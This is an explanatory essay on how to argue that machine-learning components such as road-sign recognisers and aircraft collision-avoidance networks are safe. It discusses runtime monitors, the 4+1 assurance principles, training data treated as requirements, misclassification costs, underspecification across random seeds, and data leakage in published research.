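Under the SCSC-153B objective on algorithms, developers should choose an algorithm based on the requirements and the application, not arbitrarily or only on what they already know. To support the choice, the Safety Critical Systems Club suggests that developers can cite published work, such as the literature on convolutional networks for classifying images, and will probably also have to test several algorithms on the problem. The same applies to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose for training, such as the number of layers in a network.

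Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of safety-argument templates for Dstl, also separate the type of algorithm from its particular form. They suggest that journal papers and previous operating experience could establish that the type is suitable. Their template also includes claims about the data, the training and the tools. Together, these claims might give an assessor some initial belief in the component. Results from real and simulated trials then confirm or change that belief.

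Published success is weak support for claims about a specific application. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of YOLOv3, a network that detects objects in images. A good result on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs, can show that the software is well made and processes at least 20 images a second. They think it is unlikely to support a claim about accuracy in a particular application, because the photographs probably don't represent that application's environment. A developer who wants to detect traffic lights needs results for traffic lights. In one such test, 87 per cent of the lights were detected, but the developer would still have to show that the test images resembled the roads where the car will drive. Operating experience has the same weakness. Years of using convolutional networks to sort holiday photographs provide little evidence of how often a new network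 will misread a stop sign in fog.

Familiarity can be a good reason to choose a technique. A team that has used one technique for ten years knows its usual faults, and might build a safer product with it than with a theoretically better technique it has never tried. But familiarity also biases comparisons. If the team spends six months tuning its favourite network and an afternoon on each alternative, the favourite will probably win whether or not it suits the problem. A fairer comparison would give each option similar effort, set the measures in advance, and include a simple conventional method.

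Developers often justify their choice of AI approach only after making it. Adelard describes AI development as frequently experimental, with practices that depend on the algorithm, the data and the available resources. A team may try a dozen approaches, keep the one that works and then look for papers that recommend it. Engineers find many good designs by trial and error, but an account written afterwards tends to leave out the approaches that failed. A reviewer who sees only the chosen approach can't tell whether it was clearly better or just did better by chance on the internal tests. A dated log that includes the failures would help, as would a final test on data that wasn't used to make the choice.

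Checking whether an AI paradigm suits the task is much more useful for ruling options out than for showing that a component is safe. A classifier that receives one image at a time can't measure how fast a pedestrian is moving, however much data the team collects. But even if a paradigm can represent the required behaviour, the trained model may not have learned it. For example, two convolutional networks of identical design could behave very differently if one learned from accurate labels and the other from scrambled ones.

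A developer may also have to trade explainability against performance. The Safety Critical Systems Club notes that simpler algorithms are easier to explain but may not perform well enough. Explaining a model can also change how people use it. If doctors learn that the word "unusual" in their notes strongly influences a diagnostic model, they may start writing differently, which would give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on.

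### A worked example, a collision-avoidance table

Suppose an aircraft needs a computer that advises its pilots how to avoid other aircraft, and engineers have already calculated what it should advise. (The figures here are invented.) They divided distance, bearing and relative heading into 40 values each, and the speeds of the two aircraft and the time until they reach the same height into 10 values each. The advice also depends on which of five instructions the computer gave last, so there are 40³ × 10³ × 5 = 320 million situations. For each one, a table holds a score for each of the five possible instructions, or 1.6 billion numbers. At four bytes each, they take up 6.4 gigabytes, but the aircraft's computer has only 50 megabytes to spare.

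Somebody proposes a neural network with 150,000 parameters, which would need 0.6 megabytes. The claim that a network suits this problem depends on how the team dealt with the other options:

| Option | Memory | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the full table and install more memory | 6,400 MB | Every aircraft would need a new, approved computer |
| Use half as many values for each of the six measurements | 100 MB | Still too large, and the advice becomes cruder in close encounters |
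| Store only the best instruction for each situation | 120 MB, less after ordinary compression | The computer needs the scores to blend advice between neighbouring situations |
| Write rules by hand | Very little | In simulation, the rules disagree with the table too often |
| Train a new policy by reinforcement learning | About 0.6 MB | It would discard a complete statement of what the advice should be |
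| Train a network to reproduce the table | 0.6 MB | Chosen |

A reviewer can check each of these reasons, and might doubt the third, because many neighbouring situations have the same best instruction and a compressed table could well fit. If blending makes little difference, the team should probably use the smaller table and avoid learning. Once the aircraft gets a computer with ten gigabytes to spare, the table no longer needs compressing, and this reason for choosing a network no longer applies.

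The team in this example has a good reason to train a network even though it already has an answer for every listed situation, so complete requirements do not always rule out learning. Its evidence can also be much better than the evidence for a road-sign recogniser, because testers could compare the network with the entire table in under six minutes at a million situations a second. If the network's best instruction matches the table's in 99.9 per cent of situations, 320,000 differences remain, and the team can list them all and look for any that would bring two aircraft closer together. It would then have to examine the network's behaviour between the listed situations. Mathematical proof may help, since Fenn and colleagues note that verifying a learned version of decision logic may be feasible when people can specify that logic precisely. The team also needs separate evidence that the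 table is right, because the network will copy its mistakes.

### How a simple monitor helps

Even with good evidence for the network, the team could add a monitor, a conventional program that watches the network. The monitor might block an instruction to descend whenever another aircraft is directly below and within 300 metres. Engineers can write this rule down, trace it and test every branch of it. A monitor normally has a backup to switch to, such as an older and simpler set of rules. Fenn and colleagues call one common arrangement runtime assurance. They report compelling evidence that it works well in aviation, but they see many further difficulties when the main function is learned.

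Bloomfield and colleagues describe three kinds of check, which they call guards. An environment guard checks for conditions in which the component is known to perform badly, such as poor light. A health guard monitors the component's internal state for signs of trouble. A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against fixed limits, like the rule about descending. The guards in the paper's example don't use machine learning because they need more assurance than the component they protect.

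A monitor can greatly reduce the evidence needed for the learned part. Let q be the probability that the road-sign recogniser misses a stop sign, and m the probability that a monitor then fails to catch the mistake. The probability that both fail is q × m. Suppose the target for this probability is one in a million. Without a monitor, the team would have to test the recogniser on three million independent signs without an error. A monitor could compare the car's position with a map of stop signs and slow the car if the recogniser hasn't reported a mapped sign. If q and m are each one in 1,000, the product meets the target, and it seems that 3,000 error-free tests of each part would be enough (with at least 90 per cent confidence in both results together).

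This saving depends on an assumption of independence. The probability m applies only to signs that the recogniser misses, which may not be typical. To measure m directly, the team would need about 3,000 missed signs, and at one miss per 1,000 signs, it would have to test three million signs to find them. It can use 3,000 ordinary signs instead only if the map is no more likely to be wrong about a sign that the recogniser misses than about any other.

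That may well be false. Temporary signs at roadworks are often dirty or oddly placed, and they are missing from maps. If 5 per cent of the recogniser's misses involve such signs, m is about 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or 0.051. The car then gets no warning at about one sign in 20,000, roughly 50 times the target. Making the map more accurate for permanent signs would hardly help. The team would do better to find and address each cause that affects both parts, for example by having road crews report temporary signs to the map's operator.

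Combining sensors, like letting several recognisers vote, relies on the assumption that they fail independently. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if two cameras each miss 15 per cent of vehicles independently, both miss the same vehicle about 2 per cent of the time. They want evidence that the failures are independent or, more likely, a limit on how dependent they are. Rain may produce scattered errors that the sensors can correct for one another, while an object missing from all the training data may cause every sensor to fail in the same way.

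Aviation standards reflect this division of work in their integrity levels, which run from A, the most demanding, to E. In a typical allocation that Fenn and colleagues describe, developers build the monitor to level A and the complex function only to level C. Under current processes, developers could use a learned function in this arrangement only if the function itself reached level C, the monitor detected all of its failures under all operating conditions, and none of those failures could disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think separation could meet the last condition but are unsure whether developers can meet the first two. The levels are not failure rates, so a team can't use A and C in the calculation for the stop signs.

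### Where monitors stop helping

Monitors can make a system less available. Suppose the map wrongly shows a stop sign at one junction in 1,000. A car that passes 100 junctions a day would slow down for no reason about every ten days, and a driver behind might run into it. Stricter monitors intervene more often, and Bragg and Habli (2018) warn in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that excessive safety constraints can make a system less safe overall. SMIRK's safety cage had a similar problem when it rejected many correct detections of the road worker. The effect of an unnecessary intervention also depends on whether the system has a safe state to fall back on. A car can often slow down and stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup must be good enough to fly with.

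Learned behaviour can also be unusual without being wrong. Adelard points out that an autonomous system may plan a sequence of actions whose first steps look like a failure, and that a monitor might step in when it shouldn't. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a small change in input can make a learned component's output jump, and that a monitor may miss this mistake if every output stays within the permitted limits.

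Shared equipment is another weakness. If low sun dazzles a camera that the monitor and the recogniser both use, both may fail at the same moment. A separate light sensor could alert the monitor to bad conditions, provided the team knows which conditions matter. However, Fenn and colleagues report that the designers of a different architecture expect a monitor's own sensing to be less capable than the main system's, and would rather let it use the same inputs. The team has to weigh the quality of the monitor's sensing against its independence. Shared software can also remove independence. If the monitor uses images that the main system has already cleaned up, a fault in the cleaning step affects both, so that step needs the same assurance as the monitor.

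Perception is the hardest case because there may be no simple check. A monitor can reject a report of a pedestrian moving at 200 km/h, but it can't confirm that a road is empty without detecting pedestrians itself. Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are also learned, so they need the same kind of evidence as the component they monitor. Inputs that look familiar but still cause a mistake are even harder to catch. Fenn and colleagues describe them as surprises that nobody knew about when writing the monitor's specification.

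Partial solutions exist for some perception errors. One method that Fenn and colleagues discuss enlarges the box that a network draws around an object. Its designers proved that, for every detection covered by the overlap scores measured in training, the larger box contains the whole object, so a car that avoids the box also avoids the object. The proof covers objects that the network locates inaccurately, but not a pedestrian it misses entirely, because there is then no box to enlarge.

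## Whether the principles hold when data replaces the specification

Monitors limit how much depends on a learned component, but the developer still has to argue that the component is good enough for whatever does depend on it. Hawkins and colleagues wrote their 4+1 principles with conventional software in mind, and claimed that the principles hold in every domain. A component that learned its behaviour from photographs is a hard test of that claim.

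Dstl commissioned something close to such a test from a consortium led by Frazer-Nash. According to McCloskey and colleagues, the consortium wanted to know which safety arguments people can and can't make about autonomous systems with emergent behaviour. It based its answer on the 4+1 principles, leaving four essentially unchanged and rewording the one about intent. Its 2019 summary lists a difficulty under every principle.

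Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, started from the same five principles but were more pessimistic. They judged that developers of learned components could arguably satisfy only two with the methods of the time: writing requirements at the system level and matching confidence to risk.

### Hazards that nobody can list

Under the 4+1 principles, developers start with requirements that cover each way the software could contribute to a hazard. McCloskey and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to identify every situation an autonomous system will meet, and therefore every way it could fail. For example, a lorry on a motorway might be carrying stop signs to a building site, with one facing backwards. The car behind brakes because its recogniser reads the sign correctly, so a requirement about misread signs would not help.

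Requirements that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. One might make the car keep to the last speed limit it read, and another might make it ignore any reading with low confidence. If mud covers the sign that ends a 30 mph limit at some roadworks, the car will carry on at 30 mph among traffic doing 70.

McCloskey and colleagues suggest partial specifications, which state what people know about the right behaviour and leave the rest open. An example would be "The car must not stop for a sign that is moving". This rule covers a sign on a moving lorry, but someone has to think of that case before they can write the rule.

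This difficulty comes more from the open road than from machine learning, since a hand-coded recogniser would also read the sign on the lorry. That may be why Banks and Ashmore think developers can satisfy this principle. A team can usually write down what the system needs from the component, even if it can't prove that its list of hazards is complete.

### From keeping the intent to embodying it

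The original principle about intent requires developers to maintain the intent of requirements as they break them down. In the Frazer-Nash version, the detailed design must "embody the intent of the software safety requirements". McCloskey and colleagues explain that breaking requirements down into a hierarchy is difficult in machine learning because developers work by trial and error and each part of the design depends on many others.

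For example, a road-sign team that is short of photographs might use the common technique of adding a mirror image of each one. This does no harm to a no-entry sign, but it turns every "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign that still has its old label. The requirement, the original labels and the mirroring tool were all correct. The problem comes from combining them, so a reviewer who checked each item against the one above it could miss the fault. McCloskey and colleagues therefore want developers to justify every design step as they take it, including its effect on earlier decisions.

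The new wording has advantages. It applies to a component whose requirements have only one level, and it covers decisions that nobody would normally call requirements, such as image size. It also directs attention to the result, so a team can't satisfy it just by producing a complete set of links between documents.

Replacing the specification with data removes the series of small comparisons that made the case for the plant shutdown software convincing. The reviewer of the road-sign system has to compare "misreads fewer than one stop sign in a thousand" directly with a million photographs.

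It's also unclear what the "detailed design" of a neural network is. If it means the trained parameters, nobody can read them, so the only way to find out whether they embody the intent is to test the model against its requirements. The next principle already requires that test, so only four of the five principles would be distinct. If it means the data and the training settings, a reviewer can examine them, but good data don't guarantee a good model. The second interpretation is more useful because it gives the reviewer something separate to check.

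### Training data as requirements

Banks and Ashmore develop that second interpretation. In conventional aircraft software, high-level requirements describe what the software should do, and low-level requirements describe how, often in pseudo-code or formulae that leave a programmer little to guess. A learned component has only high-level requirements. Banks and Ashmore argue that its training data serve as an abstract form of low-level requirements, because the data, along with the network's structure and the learning algorithm, largely determine the component's behaviour.

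If so, reviewers can ask of the data what they would have asked of the requirements. DO-178C has seven checks for low-level requirements. Banks and Ashmore turned them into nine areas in which a team needs confidence in its data:

| Check on a low-level requirement | Corresponding areas for training data | Example for the road-sign recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with the high-level requirement | Sufficient; covers normal and abnormal inputs | Includes images from a camera with a cracked lens |
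| Accurate and consistent | Correct in form and meaning; no contradictions | Two labellers haven't given the same sign different labels |
| Compatible with the target computer | The same | Images have the format that the car's computer uses |
| Verifiable | The same | Somebody can check a label against the original scene |
| Conforms to standards | The same | Files follow the project's data standard |
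| Traceable | Relates to the intent of the high-level requirement | Each group of images has a stated purpose |
| Algorithmically correct | Relates to the intent; free of bias; correct in form and meaning | Stop signs don't appear only in sunny photographs |

The worked example is a drone that must detect when it has landed on an unprepared strip, where it can't use the usual switch on the wheels. A network classifies readings from accelerometers, a laser altimeter and an airspeed sensor as "in air", "on approach", "landing" or "landed". A very smooth landing in the wet can look like flight, because the altimeter picks up false reflections and the accelerometers register almost nothing. The data then contain nearly identical readings with different but correct labels. A reviewer would call this a contradiction in a written specification. More labelling can't resolve it, and the designers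 may have to add a sensor.

That example is good support for treating data as requirements, since reviewing the data exposes a mistake in the aircraft's design. The method is less helpful for what the data leave out. Banks and Ashmore describe the nine areas as a bare minimum. Their table accounts for every item on DO-178C's list, but learned components might also need checks that DO-178C never had.

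Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. A specification can cover an infinite number of inputs, while a training set contains a finite number of examples that may not represent the rest. For example, the requirement "Recognise every stop sign, wherever the sun is" covers backlit signs, which even a million training photographs would miss if they were all taken with the sun behind the camera.

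The two positions are compatible if the data count as an incomplete set of low-level requirements. A team can review what the data contain, but it needs another way to address what they leave out. Salay and Czarnecki propose that the team write both requirements for the data and the strongest partial specification it can.

One kind of partial specification gives necessary or sufficient conditions. Salay and Czarnecki give two examples for pedestrians: anything over eight feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian, and a standing object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs almost certainly is. Road signs are easier to specify, because British regulations define a stop sign's shape, colours and lettering. The team can state that every stop sign has eight sides, but it still has to connect "eight sides" to pixels, and snow may cover half the outline. Salay and Czarnecki call this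 the grounding problem. It is more severe for a pedestrian rule about arms and legs, because nobody can fully specify an arm either.

Another kind is an invariant, a change to the input that should leave the answer the same. If F is the recogniser, I is an image and g is an operation such as adding light snow, then

F(g(I)) = F(I)

for every image I. A team can test this without labelling anything, by adding snow to its photographs and looking for answers that change. It has to limit g, because enough snow will hide any sign. Mirroring is an invariant for no-entry signs but not for "turn left", so writing down the invariants would have exposed the earlier mistake. But an invariant only tests consistency. A recogniser that answered "50" to every picture would pass perfectly.

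Intent also helps a team decide which cases to look for. In the University of York blog post *The importance of intent* (2019), Ashmore returns to the problem of deciding when an aircraft is on the ground. The intent covers damaged sensors, crosswinds and wet runways, even if nobody breaks the requirement down formally. For a learned component, the team can list such cases and ask how the training data represent each one and how verification addresses it. Ashmore admits that these questions may be hard to answer because collecting data on some failures would be difficult or even unethical.

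### What each mistake costs

Some of the intent isn't in the photographs. Suppose the recogniser assigns a dirty sign a 20 per cent probability of being "stop" and an 80 per cent probability of being "50 mph". On an invented scale, missing a stop sign carries a penalty of 100 and stopping for a speed-limit sign carries a penalty of 5.

| Answer | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| "50 mph" | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
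| "Stop" | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |

The safer answer is "stop", although the sign is four times as likely to be a speed limit. More generally, if p is the probability of a stop sign, the car should stop whenever 100p is greater than 5(1 − p), that is, when p is above about 4.8 per cent.

The team can apply these costs after training, as here, or include them in the loss function by giving each stop-sign example 20 times the weight. An ideally trained network would then give "stop" a probability of about 83 per cent for the same image, and the car could choose the most likely answer. Either method works alone, but if one engineer weights the loss function and another applies the costs afterwards, the costs are counted twice and the car will stop for anything with a true probability above about one in 400. Each engineer's work would look correct to a reviewer who saw only that part.

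Somebody has to justify the costs of 100 and 5. McCloskey and colleagues say that developers choose which errors to accept according to the outcome of each, but the people who train the network rarely know those outcomes, which depend on the car's brakes, the road and the traffic behind. The right costs therefore differ between roads. On a motorway, a needless stop might cost 60 instead of 5. Answering "stop" would then have an expected cost of 48, against 20 for "50 mph", so the car should carry on.

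The penalties for errors therefore belong in the hazard analysis for the whole car, and whoever is responsible for that analysis should approve them. They don't have to be exact. For the dirty sign, "stop" is the better answer as long as missing a stop sign is more than four times as bad as stopping needlessly, and that claim is much easier to defend than exact values of 100 and 5. Salay and Czarnecki would require developers to analyse whether the loss function represents safety adequately. The integrity levels in ISO 26262 can't supply the numbers, because they rank risks from A to D without giving a ratio between them.

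The calculation also assumes that about one in five images given a 20 per cent score for "stop" shows a stop sign. An overconfident network might give the dirty sign a score of only 1 per cent. The expected costs would then appear to be 1 for "50 mph" and 4.95 for "stop", and the car would drive through the junction. A team that relies on costs needs a separate requirement for the accuracy of the probabilities, because a limit of one error in a thousand doesn't cover it.

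### Meeting requirements that allow errors

The Frazer-Nash list keeps, word for word, the requirement that the software satisfy its safety requirements, but the evidence for it changes. McCloskey and colleagues say that learned models are hard to interpret, which restricts or rules out analysis and may leave only testing, and no number of tests can prove that a model is right for all inputs. Four levers with three positions each have 81 combinations, so a safety case can cover them all, but the number of possible colour images of 512 by 512 pixels has about 1.9 million digits.

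Most of those images are noise. McCloskey and colleagues propose organising the tests by concepts that people understand, such as an object's position, the lighting, dirt on the lens and the weather. This makes the testing manageable but no longer exhaustive.

Conventional assessors and statisticians also treat errors differently. Salay and Czarnecki note that under ISO 26262 every failed software test is serious, because programmers can fix any error they know about. A learned component normally fails some of its tests. If the road-sign recogniser made two errors on 6,300 independent photographs, a conventional assessor would see two unfixed defects, but a statistician could still conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate was below one in a thousand.

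Both have a point. The recogniser meets its requirement only because the requirement allows a certain rate of error. But the two errors may be systematic rather than random. If the recogniser misreads a particular sign because of the tree behind it, it may misread that sign every morning, and the people who live nearby will face far more risk than average. It is probably best to use a statistical requirement and still investigate every failure for a cause that will recur.

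### Behaviour that nobody expected

Hazardous behaviour that the requirements don't cover is the hardest thing to find in a learned component, because a reviewer can't search the parameters for it. McCloskey and colleagues show defaced signs that an AI system recognised as 45 mph speed limit signs. A team could have met all its requirements for clean signs without having any reason to suspect this behaviour.

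A recogniser can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. British stop signs normally have a thick white line across the road beside them. A network might learn to rely on the line, pass every test, and then fail at a junction where resurfacing has removed it. Salay and Czarnecki treat this as unintended behaviour and propose that developers analyse why tests passed as well as why they failed. For the road-sign team, that could mean editing the line out of the test images and running them again.

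Allsopp, McCloskey and colleagues (2020), in *Generating the Evidence Necessary to Support Machine Learning Safety Claims*, extended the Frazer-Nash work by modelling the development process. Their model shows the items a team produces, how information flows between them and how each step transforms it, so that engineers can search systematically for places where a hazardous error could enter. In the road-sign project, engineers would find the mirroring step between the labelled photographs and the training set, and ask how it could affect a label. This applies a familiar kind of hazard analysis to the development process. It should find mistakes that people introduce, but it's less likely to find a problem like the white line, where every step worked as intended.

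The remaining defence is to contain the behaviour. Salay and Czarnecki describe a cautious, hand-written rule that takes over whenever the learned classifier has low confidence. For stop signs, the rule might treat any eight-sided sign as a stop sign. The rule would not help if the network misread a defaced sign with high confidence. Banks and Ashmore accept that containment could resolve some of these problems, but warn that it could also cancel out the benefits of using machine learning.

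### How much confidence is enough

Under the "+1" principle, confidence should match the software's contribution to risk. Banks and Ashmore consider this achievable, while McCloskey and colleagues list it as a difficulty because no integrity levels existed for learned software in 2019. They disagree less than it seems, because the confidence a team needs depends on the system and how people use it, whether or not the software is learned.

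A team has no way to tell when it has that confidence. A conventional developer moving up a level can look up the extra activities the standard requires. The road-sign team might add a third labeller, collect ten times as many night photographs or hire an independent tester, but there is no agreed scale for judging which of these would justify the move from ten trial cars to a million cars on the road. McCloskey and colleagues recommend a bespoke confidence argument for each system until the field agrees on good practice. Later documents such as ISO/PAS 8800 give developers more guidance than they had in 2019, but they list activities without providing a way to measure confidence.

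### How much of ISO 26262 carried over

Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure how far ISO 26262, the car safety standard, depended on conventional software. Building on *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), they judged which of the 83 software methods in the standard's 2011 edition would still work without a specification, or without an implementation that people can read. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the results over the standard's four integrity levels.

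| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |
| Neither (implied by the first two rows) | At most 26% | 49–52% |

A neural network that recognises pedestrians has neither, so it belongs in the last row, which Salay and Czarnecki did not calculate. The figures in that row assume that a method which still applies after each loss separately also applies after both together. On that assumption, about half of the testing methods and at most a quarter of the verification methods still apply.

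The methods that don't transfer include ten design principles for code, such as avoiding recursion and limiting pointers. Inspections and walk-throughs need a model that people can interpret. Most mechanisms for detecting and handling errors in the wider system do transfer, although plausibility checks work only for what the partial specification covers.

These percentages are easy to over-interpret because they depend on the authors' judgement of each method, and the weights reflect the standard's recommendations, not how many faults a method finds. They also describe a document that is now 15 years old. ISO has since published ISO 21448 (2022), which covers hazards caused by a function's limits rather than by a malfunction, and ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI, so a car maker today would not have to assure a learned component with the 2011 methods alone.

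The standard's techniques depended on conventional code much more than its aims did. Salay and Czarnecki kept its basic assumption, that enough rigour in development can reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. They could often keep a method's purpose while changing the technique, for instance by replacing branch coverage with measures of neuron activity.

### Outdated principles or unmet ones

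Ashmore and Sharp doubt that the 4+1 principles suit new technologies, because people associate the principles so closely with traditional software. They would still accept them for the program itself if it is largely traditional and only the hardware is new.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) look for the gaps that developers must close to give AI-based systems a level of integrity comparable to that of conventional systems. They trace these gaps to the causes of uncertainty in the safety arguments. They propose extending conventional assurance, and claim only that a combination of extensions may partly reduce the gaps. *The Safety of Autonomy* similarly holds that autonomous systems do not overturn established safety principles, such as the need to find single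 points of failure, but that the methods need additions or revision.

One way to choose between these readings is to ask whether a component that violates a principle is dangerous. The mirrored "turn left" signs violate the principle about intent, and a car could turn the wrong way as a result. This is a real fault, so current practice needs to change rather than the principle. By contrast, the collision-avoidance network's developers never broke the requirement down into smaller ones for the network to implement, but they could compare its output with the entire table. The principle's original wording refers to decomposition, so it would count against this network even though the evidence for it is unusually good.

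Burton and colleagues therefore have the better case on intent, but Ashmore and Sharp's complaint about decomposition is fair. The Frazer-Nash wording keeps intent and drops decomposition, which is a sensible fix even if "embody" is vague. Ashmore and Sharp also offer no survey to support their claim about what people have in mind, so it remains a belief. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities*, the 2026 preprint with 20 precepts, offers some indirect support. It reports that some precepts for human organisations apply to AI more directly than they do through software assurance. This suggests that software may not always be the best starting point, though the mapping is the preprint's own.

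### Five principles and nine templates

The Frazer-Nash consortium needed nine argument templates to turn its five principles into evidence. According to McCloskey and colleagues, the top template argues that the system is safe. Others argue that:

- the team has identified the system's hazards and managed the learned software's contribution to them;
- it has identified the safety requirements for each concern and satisfied them;
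- it has managed hazards that arise in development;
- its tests, analyses and reviews are sufficient (one template for each).

Growth from five items to nine is weak evidence that the list has reduced nothing, because a team can reuse the template for tests under every requirement, and nearly all of the nine items elaborate on something already in the principles. A stronger objection is that the last three items assume three usable kinds of evidence. For a learned component, much of the argument depends on the template for tests, which isn't apparent from the principles.

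Some of the study's concerns also fall outside the five principles. McCloskey and colleagues separately discuss people who supervise an autonomous system and may have to take over from it. A driver who trusts the road-sign recogniser may stop watching the road and be unable to react when it misses a sign. They suggest System Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats the human as one of the system's controls and looks for ways human error could break a safety constraint. The 4+1 principles are about software, so this is a gap only if someone presents them as enough for the whole system.

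Later work is no shorter. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for Dstl, is 135 pages long. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) again begins with the principles of classical assurance before considering how to apply them to AI. Specialists evidently find general principles a useful starting point but need much more than the principles alone.

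People could test whether the principles reduce the problem or only give its parts convenient names. In 2019 the consortium was looking for autonomy projects on which to demonstrate its structure. A demonstration would show that teams can fill in the templates, but a comparison would be more informative. Researchers could plant faults in several learned components, such as mirrored signs, a penalty that two engineers have both applied, or training photographs without low sun. One group of assessors would get only the five principles, another the nine templates, and a third a staged method such as AMLAS, all with the same time and access to the project. If the first group found as many faults as the others, that would show the five principles do reduce the problem.

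The same experiment could test the wording of the principles. If independent assessors examined one design and disagreed about whether it embodied the intent of its requirements, that principle would be too vague to support a safety case. If they agreed that a component satisfied all five principles, but it then failed dangerously in a way the operators could have foreseen, the list would be incomplete. For a fair test, the assessors would have to record their verdicts before anyone knew about the failure.

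## Whether a sound process predicts sound behaviour

Assessors who agreed that a component satisfied all five principles would base much of that verdict on how the team worked. Conventional assessors also base their confidence in software on compliance with process objectives, as Standish describes. Research on machine learning since 2020 gives two reasons to be careful with this reasoning. The same sound process can produce models that behave differently, and a faulty process can make a poor model look good. An older method, developed for conventional software, turns process evidence into a probability and shows how strong that evidence is.

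### Fifty models from one process

Training uses random numbers, for example to set a network's initial parameters and to shuffle the examples. A random seed determines these numbers, and engineers usually pick it arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and changed only the seed. A reviewer comparing the data, labels, code and settings of any two copies would have found no other difference.

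The 50 models classified an average of 75.9 per cent of images correctly on the standard test for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests on images that differed from the training data in some chosen way. On pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the best and worst models would be about half a point apart on the standard test and about 11 points apart on pixelated images.

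D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They reported the problem in medical imaging and language processing.

For example, suppose a very small stop-sign recogniser has two inputs: o is 1 if a sign has eight sides, and w is 1 if there is a white line across the road beside it. The recogniser calculates a score of ao + bw and reports a stop sign if the score is above 0.5. In the team's photographs, every stop sign has a white line beside it and no other sign does, so o and w are always equal. Any a and b that add up to 1 will therefore classify every photograph correctly, in both training and testing.

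The seed determines which pair the team gets. Because o and w are always equal, each training step changes a and b by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. If a and b start at 0.5 and −0.1, they finish at 0.8 and 0.2; if they start at −0.2 and 0.3, they finish at 0.25 and 0.75. At a junction without the line, the first recogniser gives the stop sign a score of 0.8 and the car stops, while the second gives it 0.25 and the car drives on.

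A record of the process describes all 50 ResNet models equally well, so it can't support a claim about their behaviour that is true of some and false of others.

A defender of process evidence could fairly answer that the process was incomplete, because a good team would have run the stress tests and rejected the weaker models. But that team would be relying on tests of the finished models, and only for conditions it had thought of. The 2.4-point effect may not apply to newer networks, since ResNet-50 was already an old design in 2020, and pixelated images matter only if the component will encounter something like them. The argument from the small recogniser applies to any design, wherever the data don't determine which of two features the model should use.

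A team can measure how much behaviour varies between models trained by the same process. It could train ten sign recognisers with different seeds and test them all in fog. If they each missed between 2.0 and 2.2 per cent of signs, the team would have some reason to expect the same of next month's retrained version. If they missed between 1 and 9 per cent, it would have to test every new version in fog before release. Similar overall scores do not show that models behave alike, because two models that are each wrong on 24.1 per cent of images could, in principle, disagree on nearly half of all the images.

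### How a faulty process improves the score

Leakage is a fault in the way people collect, sample or prepare data that gives a model a clue to the right answers which it would not have in real use. The usual result is a test score that is too high. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types:

| Type of leakage | Example |
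|---|---|
| No separate test set | A team tests a recogniser on the photographs it learned from |
| Preparing training and test data together | A team copies its rare signs to balance the data and only then splits it, so copies of one photograph end up in both sets |
| Choosing inputs with the help of the test data | A team keeps the measurements that best predict the answers in both sets |
| Duplicates | The same photograph is in both sets |
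| Inputs that give the answer away | A study predicted high blood pressure from data that included patients' use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Data from the future | A team trains on this year's records and tests on last year's |
| Related examples | A study of tissue images had the same patients in both sets |
| An unrepresentative test set | A study of autism left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

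Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers across 17 fields. An earlier version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), counted 329. A running list on Princeton University's web page of the same name had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These counts involve some judgement. For example, the 2022 version included all 62 papers in one radiology review, while the running list includes 16 of them. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their total as a lower bound because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. They didn't take a random sample, so their total can't show what share of all machine-learning papers has leakage.

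Kapoor and Narayanan examined one field, civil war prediction, in detail. Several political scientists had claimed that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. From 124 papers found in a search, Kapoor and Narayanan kept the 12 that predicted civil war, used separate test data, and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 had data leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex models were better. All four had appeared in leading journals.

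One of the four papers, by Wang, compared models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen case of war a higher risk than a randomly chosen case of peace. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Wang's complex models scored 0.14 higher than logistic regression. But Wang had incorrectly reused a data set in which software had estimated the missing values, and such estimates can carry information from one part of the data to another. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the error, the difference fell to 0.01. In the other three papers, the complex models did no better than logistic regression once the leaks were fixed.

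The 2022 version adds that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. A safety assessor who receives only a test report is in the same position as the journals' readers. Experts can miss such errors too. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times before anyone discovered its data leakage.

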